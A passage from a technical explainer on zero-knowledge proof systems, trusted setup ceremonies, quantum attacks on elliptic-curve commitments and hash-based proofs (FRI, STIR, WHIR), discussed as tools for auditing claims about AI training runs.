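Holding a new ceremony for every change to a model would be a serious nuisance. *PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) introduced PlonK, a system that avoids this with a *universal* setup, in which the same powers of τ serve every circuit up to a certain size. Separate polynomials describe the circuit, and anyone can commit to them using only the published points. If the developer adds a layer, it makes new commitments with the same powers of τ.

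PlonK's proofs are larger than Groth16's, and by the paper's count its prover does about 1.1 to 3 times as much elliptic-curve work, depending on the circuit. The sizes below are calculated from the number of curve points and 32-byte field elements in each proof.

| System | Contents of a proof | Size on BN254 | Size on BLS12-381 | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 3 points | 128 bytes | 192 bytes | One per circuit |
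| PlonK, small proofs | 7 points, 7 numbers | 448 bytes | 560 bytes | Universal |
| PlonK, faster prover | 9 points, 7 numbers | 512 bytes | 656 bytes | Universal |

A few hundred bytes hardly matter to an auditor of a training run. Much of the effort to shrink these proofs comes from blockchains, where users pay for each byte.

### Setup ceremonies

Someone has to choose τ, and that person could keep a copy. They ordinarily can't prove they deleted it, because digital data can be copied. The usual solution is a *ceremony* in which many people contribute to τ and nobody learns it.

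Each participant takes the current points, picks a secret random number r, and multiplies the first power by r, the second by r², and so on. If the old secret was τ, the new one is rτ, and the participant never needed to know τ. Three participants could have produced the parameters of the KZG example like this:

| Participant | Secret number | τG afterwards | τ²G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2G | 4G |
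| Second | 3 | 6G | 2G |
| Third | 15 | 5G | 8G |

The final secret τ is 2 · 3 · 15 = 90, or 5 modulo 17. If the first two participants collude, they know that τ is 6 times the third number, but that number could be anything from 1 to 16, and so could τ. τ stays secret as long as one participant picks a random number and destroys it, even if everyone else is dishonest.

The others have to check each contribution. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lists three checks: the participant knows the number r that links the new points to the old ones, the new points are successive powers of one number, and r isn't zero. Without the first check, the last participant could discard all earlier contributions and publish powers of a number they chose.

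According to *How do trusted setups work?* (2022), the first ceremony for a major system, held for the cryptocurrency Zcash in 2016, was so complicated that it could have only six participants. In 2017, Bowe, Gabizon and Miers split the Groth16 setup into a general phase, which produces powers of τ, and a second phase for the particular circuit. The general phase no longer needs a fixed list of participants (Pruden and Matlala, 2021), so thousands of people can join.

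Ethereum's 2023 KZG ceremony was much larger, with 141,416 contributions over 208 days (Ethereum Foundation, 2024). Many came from people who each controlled several linked addresses, but extra contributions can't weaken the result. Fourteen special contributions took their randomness from sources such as a satellite, a chemical explosion and a dice tower, in case the standard software had a flaw.

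The result is of little use to a neural network prover, though. According to the figures in *Lite-PoT*, Ethereum's application needs between 2¹² and 2¹⁵ (32,768) powers of τ, while a single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries. *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, a ceremony running since 2019, is a better fit because it provides more than 530 million powers, for circuits of up to 2²⁸ constraints.

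The one-honest-participant rule suits parties who distrust each other. If an American and a Chinese auditor both contribute and each destroys their own number, neither has to trust the other. With a universal setup, they can join after the original ceremony, because anyone can update the powers of τ. But they must do so before the developer makes its proofs, since an update doesn't repair proofs made with the old parameters.

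### The published points still determine the secret

This keeps τ secret only from attackers with limited computing power. The participants destroy their numbers, but G and τG remain public, and only one value of τ matches them. In the group with 17 elements, anyone can find that τ = 5 by calculating G, 2G, 3G and so on until they reach the published point 5G. In a real group, the same search would take far too long on an ordinary computer.

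The formal definitions include this limit. *SoK*, a survey of such setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, defines a secure reference string as one from which no *efficient* attacker can find the secret. Gabizon and colleagues likewise assume that no efficient algorithm can calculate the secret from its published powers.

An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms, for example with a large quantum computer, can recover the secret by solving a single discrete logarithm problem. That secret is behind every proof that uses the same parameters. The attacker doesn't need anything the participants deleted, so 141,416 honest participants offer no more protection than one, however thoroughly they destroyed their hardware.

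### Commitments without a secret setup

Some elliptic-curve commitments need no ceremony. The basic one is the *Pedersen commitment*. To commit to a number a, the prover picks a random number r and publishes aP + rQ, where P and Q are two public points.

Suppose Q = 5P in a group of 17 elements and the commitment is 11P. It could contain a = 1 with r = 2, or a = 6 with r = 1, and every other value of a also fits with exactly one r. So the commitment reveals nothing about a, even to someone with unlimited computing power. But a prover who finds out that Q = 5P can switch between these values, so binding depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

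Nobody has to choose the 5 if both points come from a hash. Wang and colleagues describe hashing a public string twice, once with a 0 attached and once with a 1. Some number k with Q = kP still exists, but nobody ever knew it, so there is no secret to destroy. KZG can't use this method because its points must be one point multiplied by successive powers of the same number, and hashing gives points with no known relation.

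With more public points, one Pedersen commitment can hold a whole list, as a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + … + rQ. A polynomial commitment also needs a way for the prover to prove the polynomial's value at a point without sending the list.

*Hyrax* arranges the data in a square and commits to each row separately. Take a table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), treated as the values of a polynomial in two variables at 0 and 1. That polynomial is 1 + 2x₁ + x₂. The row commitments, without the random masks, are P₁ + 2P₂ and 3P₁ + 4P₂. To find the value at (3, 5), the verifier first combines the rows with the weights 1 − 3 = −2 and 3, which she can do on the commitments themselves:

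−2(P₁ + 2P₂) + 3(3P₁ + 4P₂) = 7P₁ + 8P₂.

The prover sends the combined row (7, 8), and the verifier checks that it matches. She then weights its entries with 1 − 5 = −4 and 5 and gets −28 + 40 = 12, which is indeed 1 + 2 · 3 + 5. For a table of N entries, the prover sends about √N row commitments and the verifier does about √N work. A matrix with 4,096 rows takes 4,096 points, or 197 kilobytes on BLS12-381, where KZG needs 48 bytes. (To keep the combined row private, the prover proves the last step in zero knowledge instead of sending the row.)

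*Bulletproofs* shrinks the list by halves. Suppose the prover has committed to (7, 8) as C = 7P₁ + 8P₂. It sends two cross terms, L = 7P₂ and R = 8P₁, and the verifier replies with a random number, say 3. The prover merges its two entries into 7 + 3 · 8 = 31, and both sides merge the public points into 3P₁ + P₂. The new commitment has to satisfy

31(3P₁ + P₂) = L + 3C + 9R,

and both sides come to 93P₁ + 31P₂. A list of two has become a list of one, and the claimed value of the polynomial can be folded along with it. A list of 17 million entries takes 24 such rounds with two points each, about 2.3 kilobytes in all. The verifier, however, has to merge all 17 million public points, so the proof is short but slow to check. Hyrax can use the same method on its combined row, which is much shorter.

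### What the neural network provers use

Xia and colleagues measured both pairing-based and hash-based provers. HyperKZG in the table is a variant of KZG for polynomials in many variables, and Orion is a hash-based scheme.

| Prover | What it proves | Commitment | Curve | Secret setup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | A language model's forward pass | Hyrax-style | BLS12-381 | No |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step for a small adapter | Hyrax-style | BLS12-381 | No |
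| DeepProve | A forward pass or a whole generated text | HyperKZG | BN254 | Yes |
| ZKTorch | Part of a network, in this test | KZG | BN254 | Yes |
| Expander | One transformer block, in this test | Hyrax, KZG or Orion | BN254 (none for Orion) | Only with KZG |

None of the five provers in the table uses Groth16. A sixth, VeriDP, handles differentially private training of small networks, and Xia and colleagues don't name its commitment scheme.

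zkLLM and VeriLoRA use Hyrax over the BLS12-381 curve. The curve has a pairing, but Hyrax never uses it, so neither system needs a ceremony. They were also the only two systems that worked on models with 7 billion parameters in these tests; DeepProve failed at that size in every configuration. Xia and colleagues found no open-source hash-based prover that could handle a large language model from end to end. With existing open-source software, a developer can therefore prove something about a large model without a secret setup, but still has to rely on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

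## What a quantum computer could forge and what would stay private

A large enough quantum computer would let an attacker prove false claims about training with any of the elliptic-curve systems above. The attack would start with a single calculation on data that anyone can download. The attacker still couldn't recover the weights or training data from old proofs, as long as those proofs were zero-knowledge.

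### From public points to a false opening

In the KZG example, the published points were G, 5G and 8G, the secret was τ = 5 and the polynomial was x² + 3. A quantum computer needs only G and 5G to recover τ, which is the discrete logarithm of 5G, and a laptop can then do the rest of the forgery.

The prover's commitment was C = 11G. The correct value at z = 2 was 7, with the opening proof W = 7G. Suppose a forger wants to claim that the value is 10. The verifier checks that

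e(W, τH − zH) = e(C − yG, H),

so W has to hide a number that gives 11 − 10 = 1 when multiplied by τ − z = 3. Modulo 17 that number is 6, because 6 · 3 = 18, which is 1. The forger sends W = 6G and the check passes.

A prover who doesn't know τ can't do this. They have to divide polynomials, and (x² + 3 − 10) / (x − 2) leaves a remainder of −3 because 10 is the wrong value. A forger who knows τ divides numbers instead, which works unless z equals τ.

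The forger doesn't need to know the polynomial, because they can multiply the point C − yG by 1/(τ − z). An outsider could therefore open a developer's published commitment to values they choose. For example, a rival could "prove" that the developer's model failed a safety test.

A forger who can open commitments to false values can prove false statements. In a system such as PlonK, the verifier checks an equation between several opened values. The forger picks numbers that satisfy the equation and opens the commitments to those numbers. This also works against a live auditor who sends her own random challenges, because the forger can choose the values after seeing the challenges.

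Groth16 has no separate openings, but it fails in much the same way. Its proofs rest on the identity

U(x)V(x) = W(x) + h(x)t(x),

where W is now a polynomial. An honest prover needs a polynomial h, but the verifier checks the identity only at x = τ, so someone who knows τ needs just one number in its place. Suppose there are two equations, at the points 1 and 2, so that t(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2) and t(5) = 12. If some made-up values give U(5) = 3, V(5) = 4 and W(5) = 2, the forger needs 12 = 2 + 12h modulo 17, and h = 15 works. The setup publishes enough points to build this number into the proof. The forger could enter zero for every weight, every training example and every intermediate value and still "prove" that a run stayed below 10²⁵ operations.

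### The simulator becomes the forger

The simulator in the definition of zero knowledge usually picks the challenges first. Groth16 has no challenges, so its simulator uses the setup secret instead.

That makes the simulator a forging program. Normally nobody has the secret it needs, so it serves only as part of the argument that proofs leak nothing. Anyone who obtains the secret can run it on any statement, true or false.

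No test on the proof itself can expose the forgery. An honest Groth16 prover adds random masks to A and B, making both uniformly random points, whatever the witness. The verifier's equation then determines C. A forger also sends random points for A and B, with the C that satisfies the equation. If the statement is true, genuine and forged proofs therefore have the same probability distribution. If it is false, no genuine proofs exist, but the forgery still consists of two random points and the C that fits them.

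A KZG opening has even less room for evidence of forgery, since only one W passes for each claimed value. A forger who claims the true value 7 sends 7G, the same point the honest prover sends. An auditor who received openings to both 7 and 10 at z = 2 would know that someone had the secret, but she couldn't tell from the openings which value was right.

### On-setup attacks

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google's quantum computing group, distinguishes three kinds of quantum attack. In an *on-spend* attack, the attacker has to break a key in the seconds or minutes before a blockchain records a payment. In an *at-rest* attack, they have days or longer, because the key has been public for a long time. An *on-setup* attack targets the fixed public parameters of a protocol. The attacker runs one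 quantum computation offline and can then attack as often as they like with ordinary computers.

Ethereum's KZG parameters have been public since 2023, so even a quantum computer that needed months for the calculation would be fast enough. The result is a number of about 32 bytes, which the attacker can copy, sell or give away. A government with a quantum computer could give the number to a domestic AI company, which could then forge proofs for years without using the quantum computer itself. The attacker only reads public data, so nothing would alert other countries that the parameters were no longer safe.

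A new ceremony would make the stolen number useless for future proofs, provided that verifiers stop accepting the old parameters. But the new secret number is also a discrete logarithm, so the attacker could recover it by running the quantum computation again.

### How much one computation breaks

With a universal setup, one quantum computation breaks the proofs of every developer who uses the same parameters, whatever their models look like.

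Groth16's separate setup for each circuit does little to limit the damage. The forgery above used only τ, which comes from the general first phase of the ceremony, and many circuits can share that phase. The attacker doesn't need the other secrets, including those specific to the circuit. Every circuit would need its own first phase to force the attacker to repeat the quantum computation for each one.

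Pedersen commitments, Hyrax and Bulletproofs have no setup secret, but they do have fixed public points, and the relations between those points play the same role. In the Hyrax example, the prover sent the combined row (7, 8), and the verifier weighted its entries with −4 and 5 to get 12. Suppose the group has 17 elements and a quantum computer finds that P₂ = 5P₁. The commitment to the row is then

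7P₁ + 8P₂ = 47P₁ = 13P₁.

The row (0, 6) has the same commitment, because 6P₂ = 30P₁ = 13P₁. With this row the verifier gets 13 instead of 12, because 6 · 5 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17. The prover can reach any value by shifting different amounts between the two entries. It needs only one relation between two points to do this, even if the row has thousands of entries.

Unlike a KZG forger, a Hyrax forger has to start from a row that fits the commitment. They can therefore cheat with their own commitments, but opening other people's takes another quantum computation for each commitment.

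| Scheme | What the quantum computer finds | What the attacker can then do | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| KZG | τ | Open anyone's commitment to any value | All proofs with the same powers of τ |
| Groth16 | τ | Prove any statement | All circuits with the same first phase |
| Pedersen, Hyrax, Bulletproofs | A relation between two public points | Open their own commitments to any value | All commitments that use the same points |

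Babbush and colleagues aren't consistent about the last row. They list Bulletproofs as vulnerable to on-setup attacks, but describe Orchard, a newer part of the cryptocurrency Zcash, as free of them because it needs no ceremony. But Orchard uses Halo 2, whose commitments are of the Bulletproofs type. *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Zcash's developers expect solving a single discrete logarithm on either of Orchard's two curves to be enough for an attack. The Hyrax calculation supports the developers' view, and it also applies to zkLLM and VeriLoRA.

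### Forgeries that needed no quantum computer

Faulty parameters have already made forgery possible on ordinary computers. The best-known case is Zcash. For its first ceremony, the organisers took the wireless chips out of new computers before using them and destroyed the machines afterwards (Sophos, *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting*, 2019). These precautions did not protect against the flaw, which was in the published design of the proof system. *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) explains that the public parameters included redundant elements that should have stayed secret, and that a cheater could use them to turn a valid proof of one statement into a proof of any other.

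Gabizon found the flaw in March 2018. Only four people knew about it until an upgrade removed it that October, and the company behind Zcash announced it in February 2019. According to SiliconANGLE (2019), the company said that attackers could have created coins without detection but that the flaw never affected users' privacy. The company had seen no evidence of counterfeiting but admitted that it couldn't be certain.

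In February 2026, attackers and security researchers exploited a different fault in two small blockchain applications, Veil Cash and FoomCash. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* calls these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Both applications used Groth16, but nobody had contributed to the second phase of either setup, so the parameters still contained placeholder values. Veil Cash lost 2.9 ETH, its pool's whole balance, through 29 fake withdrawals in one transaction. At FoomCash, security researchers took the money before criminals could. zkSecurity puts the amount at about $1.4–1.5 million, and rekt.news' *Default Settings* puts it at $2.26 million.

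Auditors had examined Veil Cash, but according to rekt.news the faulty verifier was outside their scope. An auditor of AI training could make the same mistake if she checks the developer's proof but not where the parameters came from.

In these two cases, people noticed because the money was gone. Forgeries are much harder to spot when there is nothing to count. In May 2026, a researcher found that a missing constraint in the Orchard circuit's equations, a fault unrelated to setups, had allowed unlimited counterfeiting since 2022. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby say they think nobody exploited it, but concede that cryptography alone can't settle whether anyone did. They proposed moving all coins to a new pool and counting them as they left the old one. An auditor who suspects a forged training proof would also have to look outside the proof, for example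 at records of chips and electricity use, which are much less exact than a coin count.

Babbush and colleagues at Google didn't want to publish their improved attack on elliptic curves, so their paper gave a zkVM proof, compressed with Groth16, of how few resources the attack needs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm produced a proof of even better figures by exploiting bugs in the program that Google's proof covered. The cryptography worked as intended. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific results still stand. But a quantum computer able to run the attack could also recover the setup secret, and anyone who got hold of that secret could forge the proof.

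### Why old proofs don't give up the weights

Attackers can store encrypted files today and decrypt them when they have a quantum computer. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* explains that this doesn't work with zero-knowledge proofs, even those built on elliptic curves, because they contain nothing to decrypt.

In Groth16, this privacy comes from random masks. A encodes α + U(τ) + rδ, where r is a random number the prover picks afresh for each proof. Suppose an attacker recovers every setup secret, computes the discrete logarithm of A and finds that U(τ) + rδ = 9, with δ = 2 and arithmetic modulo 17. If r was 4, U(τ) is 1. If r was 3, U(τ) is 3. Every other value of U(τ) also fits exactly one r, and every r is equally likely, so the attacker learns nothing about U(τ). The same goes for B, and C adds no information because A, B and the public statement already determine it.

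This is *perfect* zero knowledge, meaning that the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the fact that the statement is true, even to someone with unlimited computing power. A developer who publishes a Groth16 proof in 2026 doesn't have to worry that someone will extract the weights from it in 2046. Fuchsbauer proved, under a plausible hardness assumption, that Groth's scheme hides the witness even when a dishonest party chose the parameters. A developer who distrusts the auditor can therefore use the auditor's setup after checking that the parameters have the right form, but an auditor who distrusts the developer can't safely use the developer's setup.

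The guarantee covers only the proof, and a developer usually sends other data too. Litecoin, another cryptocurrency, hides payment amounts in Pedersen commitments, which reveal nothing by themselves. But the sender and recipient derive the commitments' random masks through an elliptic-curve key exchange. Babbush and colleagues point out that a quantum attacker could break the key exchange, get the masks and read the amounts. Such an attacker could also read training records that a developer sends to an auditor over a connection with the same kind of key exchange.

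### Hiding or binding

A commitment should be *hiding*, so that nobody can learn its contents, and *binding*, so that the prover can't change them. No commitment can be both against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A perfectly hiding commitment is consistent with every possible value, so a prover with that much power can find a way to open it to a different one. A perfectly binding commitment fits only one value, so a reader with that much power can find that value by trying them all.

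The Pedersen commitment in the earlier example, 11P with Q = 5P, is perfectly hiding, so a quantum computer can break only its binding. An *ElGamal commitment* also publishes the point rP. If that point is 2P, then r must be 2 and a must be 1, so even a quantum computer can't help the prover change a. But an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms can recover a.

Litecoin's developers built in an option to switch from Pedersen to ElGamal commitments. After the switch, a quantum attacker could read the amounts but couldn't create coins. An AI developer would be unlikely to accept that trade-off, since it would eventually expose the model's weights.

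Perfect binding is impossible for short fingerprints because many possible models share each one. Every succinct proof therefore has to rely on the difficulty of finding two models with the same fingerprint.

A short commitment isn't necessarily hiding. A KZG commitment without added randomness is neither perfectly hiding nor perfectly binding. Anyone can use it to test guesses, and a quantum attacker can also compute p(τ) from it, which is 11 in the example. The polynomial x² + 3 has this value at 5, but so do x + 6 and many others. For a weight matrix with 17 million entries, the attacker gets one equation with 17 million unknowns, which isn't enough to recover the matrix. But if they already know all the entries except one, they can calculate the last. If a commitment aP is to a single number, such as a learning rate, they can compute that number directly.

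Hash commitments could also be broken with unlimited computing power, but a quantum computer doesn't have that, and no known quantum algorithm breaks them efficiently. To hide the data, the developer hashes it together with a long random string, called a *salt*. Without a salt, anyone can check a guess at the data against the commitment, as with plain KZG.

| Commitment | Could a quantum-equipped prover change the contents? | Could a quantum-equipped reader learn them? |
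|---|---|---|
| Pedersen, or Hyrax with masks | Yes | No |
| KZG with a random polynomial added | Yes | No |
| KZG without randomness | Yes | Partly, and anyone can test guesses |
| ElGamal | No | Yes |
| Hash with a salt | Not efficiently, as far as anyone knows | Not efficiently, as far as anyone knows |
| Hash without a salt | Not efficiently, as far as anyone knows | Anyone can test guesses |

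Whether the commitments are binding still matters if the developer later moves to a quantum-resistant proof system. Zcash's *ZIP 2005*, a proposal to change the currency's rules, warns that such a system wouldn't be enough to protect existing coins. The commitments inside the coins rely on discrete logarithms, so an attacker with a quantum computer could still spend coins that never existed.

The same would happen with a model. Suppose a developer publishes a Pedersen commitment to its training data in 2027 and uses a hash-based system to prove something about that commitment in 2045. The new proof would correctly show that the developer knows some data that fit the commitment, but a developer with a quantum computer could have made up those data the week before. The fingerprints in the plan by Peigné and colleagues avoid this problem because they are hashes and Merkle roots, but zkLLMPoT's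 commitments to the weights are vulnerable to it.

### Two proofs with the same date

Suppose that in 2045 an auditor receives 192-byte Groth16 proofs from two developers, each claiming to have trained a model in March 2027 using fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The first developer did so and made its proof at the time. The second used ten times as much computation and forged its proof the week before the auditor received it, using a copy of τ that it had bought.

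Both proofs pass, and the auditor can't run any further test on the points A, B and C, for the reasons above. The date doesn't help her either, because a forger can write any date in the public statement. A digital signature from 2027 doesn't help if it used an elliptic curve, because a quantum computer can recover the signing key too.

A record from 2027 would help. If the auditor received the first proof then and kept it, or if the developer published a hash of it in a newspaper, she knows that the proof is older than the quantum computer. As a16z crypto notes, proofs made before such a machine exists remain trustworthy, though she has to be confident that nobody secretly had a quantum computer at the time. The record has to be of the proof itself, because if the second developer had published only its claim in 2027, it could still have attached a forged proof in 2045.

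Without such a record, an auditor cannot distinguish the honest developer's proof from a forgery, so the proof is no longer evidence that the developer's claim is true. Ivezic, drawing on a report by the cryptologist Andreas Renz, expects this loss of trust to be most severe where organisations have stored old attestations without a reliable date. The developer could make a new, hash-based proof, but only if it still had the weights, the data and the training records, and had published hash commitments to them in 2027.

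## How hash-based proofs work

In a hash-based proof, the prover commits to tables of numbers with Merkle trees, and the verifier checks a small random sample of the entries. The prover encodes the data before committing to it, so that even a single wrong value changes most of the table and the sample can catch it.

### From a trace to a polynomial

The prover first writes the computation as an *execution trace*, a table with one row per step and one column per variable. Suppose a training run has four steps and the only variable is a compute counter, which starts at 3 and goes up by 3 each step. The trace is then the single column 3, 6, 9, 12.

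Next, the prover finds a polynomial that takes these values at four fixed points. Working modulo 17, the points 1, 4, 16 and 13 are convenient because each is 4 times the one before. If x belongs to one row, 4x belongs to the next. The polynomial is

f(x) = x³ + 7x² + 13x + 16.

For example, f(4) = 244, which is 6 modulo 17, the counter's second value.

The rule that the counter goes up by 3 now means that f(4x) − f(x) − 3 is zero at 1, 4 and 16, the points for every row except the last, which has no next row. This expression equals 12x³ + 3x² + 5x + 14, and dividing it by (x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 16) gives 12 with no remainder. *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) calls such a rule a *transition constraint*. A *boundary constraint* fixes a single value, such as the counter's start, and works the same way with one point.

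If a developer understates the last value as 10, the division leaves a remainder. The developer can still divide at individual points, but the results don't fit a polynomial of low degree. At the eight points used below, the honest trace always gives a quotient of 12, while the false trace gives 13, 1, 8, 16, 14, 0, 15 and 6. The verifier can therefore check the whole run by checking the degree of a polynomial.

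### Encoding and committing

The prover evaluates f at eight new points, 3, 6, 12, 7, 14, 11, 5 and 10, and gets 9, 1, 1, 11, 13, 8, 7 and 10. This longer list is a *Reed–Solomon encoding* of the trace. If the last counter value were 10 instead of 12, all eight entries would change. Any two different polynomials with four coefficients agree at most at three points, so their encodings differ in at least five of the eight places.

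The *rate* of the code is the number of coefficients divided by the number of entries, here 4/8, or 1/2. Its inverse, 2, is the *blowup factor*.

The prover builds a Merkle tree over the encoded list and publishes the root. If the trace has several columns, each leaf usually holds the values of all columns at one point, as *Topos* (2022) describes. The prover commits to the quotient in the same way.

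The verifier then has to check that the quotient comes from this trace. She picks a random point outside both sets, say 2, and the prover sends f(2) = 10, f(8) = 9 and the quotient's value at 2, which is 12. She calculates 9 − 10 − 3 = −4 and 12 · (2 − 1)(2 − 4)(2 − 16) = 336, which both equal 13 modulo 17.

To prove that f(2) is 10, the prover divides f(x) − 10 by x − 2, as in KZG. KZG checks the division with a pairing, but in a hash-based proof the verifier needs a test that the quotient is a polynomial of low degree.

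### FRI, one round at a time

A polynomial of degree d is determined by d + 1 values, so the verifier could read d + 2 entries and check whether the last one fits, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) notes. For a trace with a million rows, the verifier would have to read about a million entries. FRI (Fast Reed–Solomon Interactive Oracle Proof of Proximity) needs far fewer because it repeatedly halves the size of the problem.

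The prover separates the even powers of x from the odd ones:

f(x) = (7x² + 16) + x(x² + 13).

The verifier sends a random number, say 2. The prover adds 2 times the second bracket to the first and writes y for x²:

f₁(y) = (7y + 16) + 2(y + 13) = 9y + 42,

which is 9y + 8 modulo 17. The four coefficients have become two. The eight points have become four, because 3 and 14 (which is −3) have the same square, and so do the other pairs. The prover commits to the values of f₁ at the points 9, 2, 8 and 15, which are 4, 9, 12 and 7. Another round leaves a single number, and the prover simply sends it.

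To check the round, the verifier opens f(3) = 9 and f(−3) = 13. Half their sum is the first bracket, 11. Half their difference, divided by 3, is the second bracket, which is 5 modulo 17. Then 11 + 2 · 5 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17 and matches the committed value of f₁ at 9. She repeats this check through all the rounds for several random positions. In a non-interactive proof, the Fiat–Shamir transform generates the random numbers she would otherwise choose after each commitment.

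If the first table is far from every low-degree polynomial, a random combination of its two halves almost always is too. A cheating prover therefore has to make the rounds inconsistent at many positions, and random checks are likely to find one. FRI proves only that the table is close to a low-degree polynomial, not that every entry is right. A prover could corrupt a few entries unnoticed, but it would gain nothing, because the other entries still determine the same polynomial.

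### Where the kilobytes come from

Every opened entry needs a Merkle path, so the size of a proof is roughly

number of queries × hashes per query × bytes per hash.

The number of queries depends on the rate and the desired security. SP1 Turbo, an older version of Succinct's zkVM, sets this number to 100 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the blowup factor, according to Succinct's *Security Model*. A blowup factor of 2 takes 100 queries.

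For a polynomial with 2²⁰ coefficients, about a million, at rate 1/2, the first table has 2²¹ entries. If each leaf holds the entries for x and −x, a path has 20 hashes. Each later table is half the size of the one before, so its paths are one hash shorter, down to 1. One query needs 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 hashes of 32 bytes each, so 100 queries need 672 kilobytes.

Provers can reduce this by putting 16 entries in each leaf and halving four times between commitments. Each query then needs only five paths, of 17, 13, 9, 5 and 1 hashes, or 144 kilobytes for 100 queries. The opened entries, at 16 bytes each, add 128 kilobytes, for a total of 272. The actual total is lower because paths share hashes near the root, which the prover needs to send only once. *WHIR* (Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues, 2024) lists 211 KiB (about 216 kilobytes) for a FRI proof of this size and rate, so the estimate is about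 right.

Wide traces add to this. With 1,000 columns of 4-byte values, each query must also open at least 4 kilobytes of trace data, or 400 kilobytes over 100 queries.

### Trading prover time for proof size

At rate 1/16, the same rule needs only 25 queries, and the estimate falls from 272 kilobytes to 80. But the first table is eight times as long, and the prover has to calculate and hash all of it. Arnon and colleagues give these figures for polynomials with 2²⁴ coefficients, on a single processor thread:

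| Rate | FRI proof | FRI prover time | WHIR proof | WHIR prover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 306 KiB | 28 s | 157 KiB | 34 s |
| 1/4 | 177 KiB | 47 s | 106 KiB | 62 s |
| 1/8 | 134 KiB | 93 s | 84 KiB | 120 s |
| 1/16 | 107 KiB | 190 s | 74 KiB | 250 s |

Lowering the code rate from 1/2 to 1/16 shrinks a FRI proof by about two thirds but makes the prover almost seven times slower. An AI developer would probably choose 1/2, since an auditor can easily store another 200 kilobytes and proving already takes most of the computation.

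The WHIR sizes in the table rely on a conjecture about Reed–Solomon codes. Skatharoudis (2026), in *SoK: Hash-Based Polynomial Commitments and Low-Degree Tests*, reports that the strongest form of this conjecture was disproved in late 2025. In a similar test, a WHIR proof grew from 156 KiB to 621 KiB when Arnon and colleagues used only proven bounds.

### Newer tests and other codes

FRI keeps the same rate throughout, so every round needs as many queries as the first. *STIR* ("Shift To Improve Rate"), by Arnon, Chiesa and colleagues, lowers the rate each round, as its name suggests. In the example with 2²⁰ coefficients, the prover could cut the number of coefficients to a sixteenth in each round but only halve the number of points. The rate would drop from 1/2 to 1/16, then 1/128, and so on. By the SP1 Turbo rule, five rounds would take 100, 25, 15, 10 and 8 queries, for a total of 158,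 compared with 500 for FRI.

WHIR also lowers the rate and builds the sumcheck protocol into the test. It can therefore directly prove values of polynomials in many variables, which sumcheck-based neural network provers need. Its proofs are also faster to verify, taking 1.0 milliseconds at rate 1/2 and 2²⁴ coefficients, compared with 3.9 for FRI and 3.8 for STIR.

Another group of schemes works like Hyrax, with a code and a Merkle tree in place of the curve points. In the earlier table with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the prover encodes each row (a, b) as (a, b, a + b, a + 2b), which gives (1, 2, 3, 5) and (3, 4, 7, 11). He commits to the four columns with a Merkle tree. As before, the weights are −2 and 3, and the prover sends the combined row, (7, 8). The verifier encodes it as (7, 8, 15, 23) and has the prover open a random column. If she picks the last one, she gets 5 and 11, and checks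 that −2 · 5 + 3 · 11 equals 23, the last entry of the row she encoded.

*Ligero* does this with Reed–Solomon codes. *Brakedown* uses a different code that works over almost any field and makes the prover very fast, because encoding time grows only in proportion to the data. The proofs are large, however. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows, every opened column has 4,096 values, so a few hundred columns take several megabytes.

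*Orion* shrinks the proof by using a second proof to show that the column checks passed. The result is still large. Xia and colleagues found that switching from elliptic curves to Orion made the whole proof for one transformer block about seven times larger. *BaseFold* extends FRI's folding to other codes and to polynomials in many variables. Its proofs were 7.95 MiB for 2²⁴ coefficients, in an implementation its developers hadn't optimised for size.

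### Small fields and large challenges

Elliptic-curve systems use numbers of about 256 bits because discrete logarithms are easy to find in a small group. Hash-based systems get their security from the hash function and the code, so their numbers can be much smaller. *The Small-Field Turn in Succinct Proofs*, also by Skatharoudis (2026), describes how these systems moved to 64-bit and then 31-bit fields, which suit ordinary processors.

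Two popular fields are *BabyBear*, with the prime 15 · 2²⁷ + 1, and *Mersenne-31*, with 2³¹ − 1. Reducing a product modulo a Mersenne prime takes one addition. For example, with the smaller Mersenne prime 31 = 2⁵ − 1, the product 20 · 13 = 260 equals 8 · 32 + 4. Since 32 is 1 modulo 31, this reduces to 8 + 4 = 12.

The prover also needs a set of points, such as 1, 4, 16 and 13, where repeatedly multiplying by the same number leads back to the start after a power-of-two number of steps. The largest such set has 2²⁷ points in BabyBear but only two in Mersenne-31. *Circle STARKs* (Haböck, Levit and Papini, 2024) solves this by instead using the 2³¹ points on the circle x² + y² = 1.

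Small fields restrict the model's arithmetic, though, because a sum of products that exceeds the field's range wraps around. With signed 8-bit weights and inputs, a 31-bit field can hold a sum of about 65,000 products, which is enough for most matrix multiplications. With 16-bit numbers, the sum of just two products can exceed the range, so the prover has to split the numbers into smaller pieces.

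The random challenges must also come from a larger field. For a polynomial of degree 2²⁰ over a 31-bit field, a false claim passes a check at a random point with probability up to 2²⁰/2³¹, or 1 in 2,048, so a cheater could retry until it worked. The verifier instead draws challenges from an *extension field*, whose elements are lists of several small numbers with their own rule for multiplication, much as complex numbers are pairs of real ones. Starknet, a blockchain network that uses Mersenne-31, uses lists of four, which gives about 2¹²⁴ possible challenges and lowers the chance that a false claim passes to about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The trace can stay in the small field, so most of the computation remains fast.

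### No secret setup, but no automatic privacy

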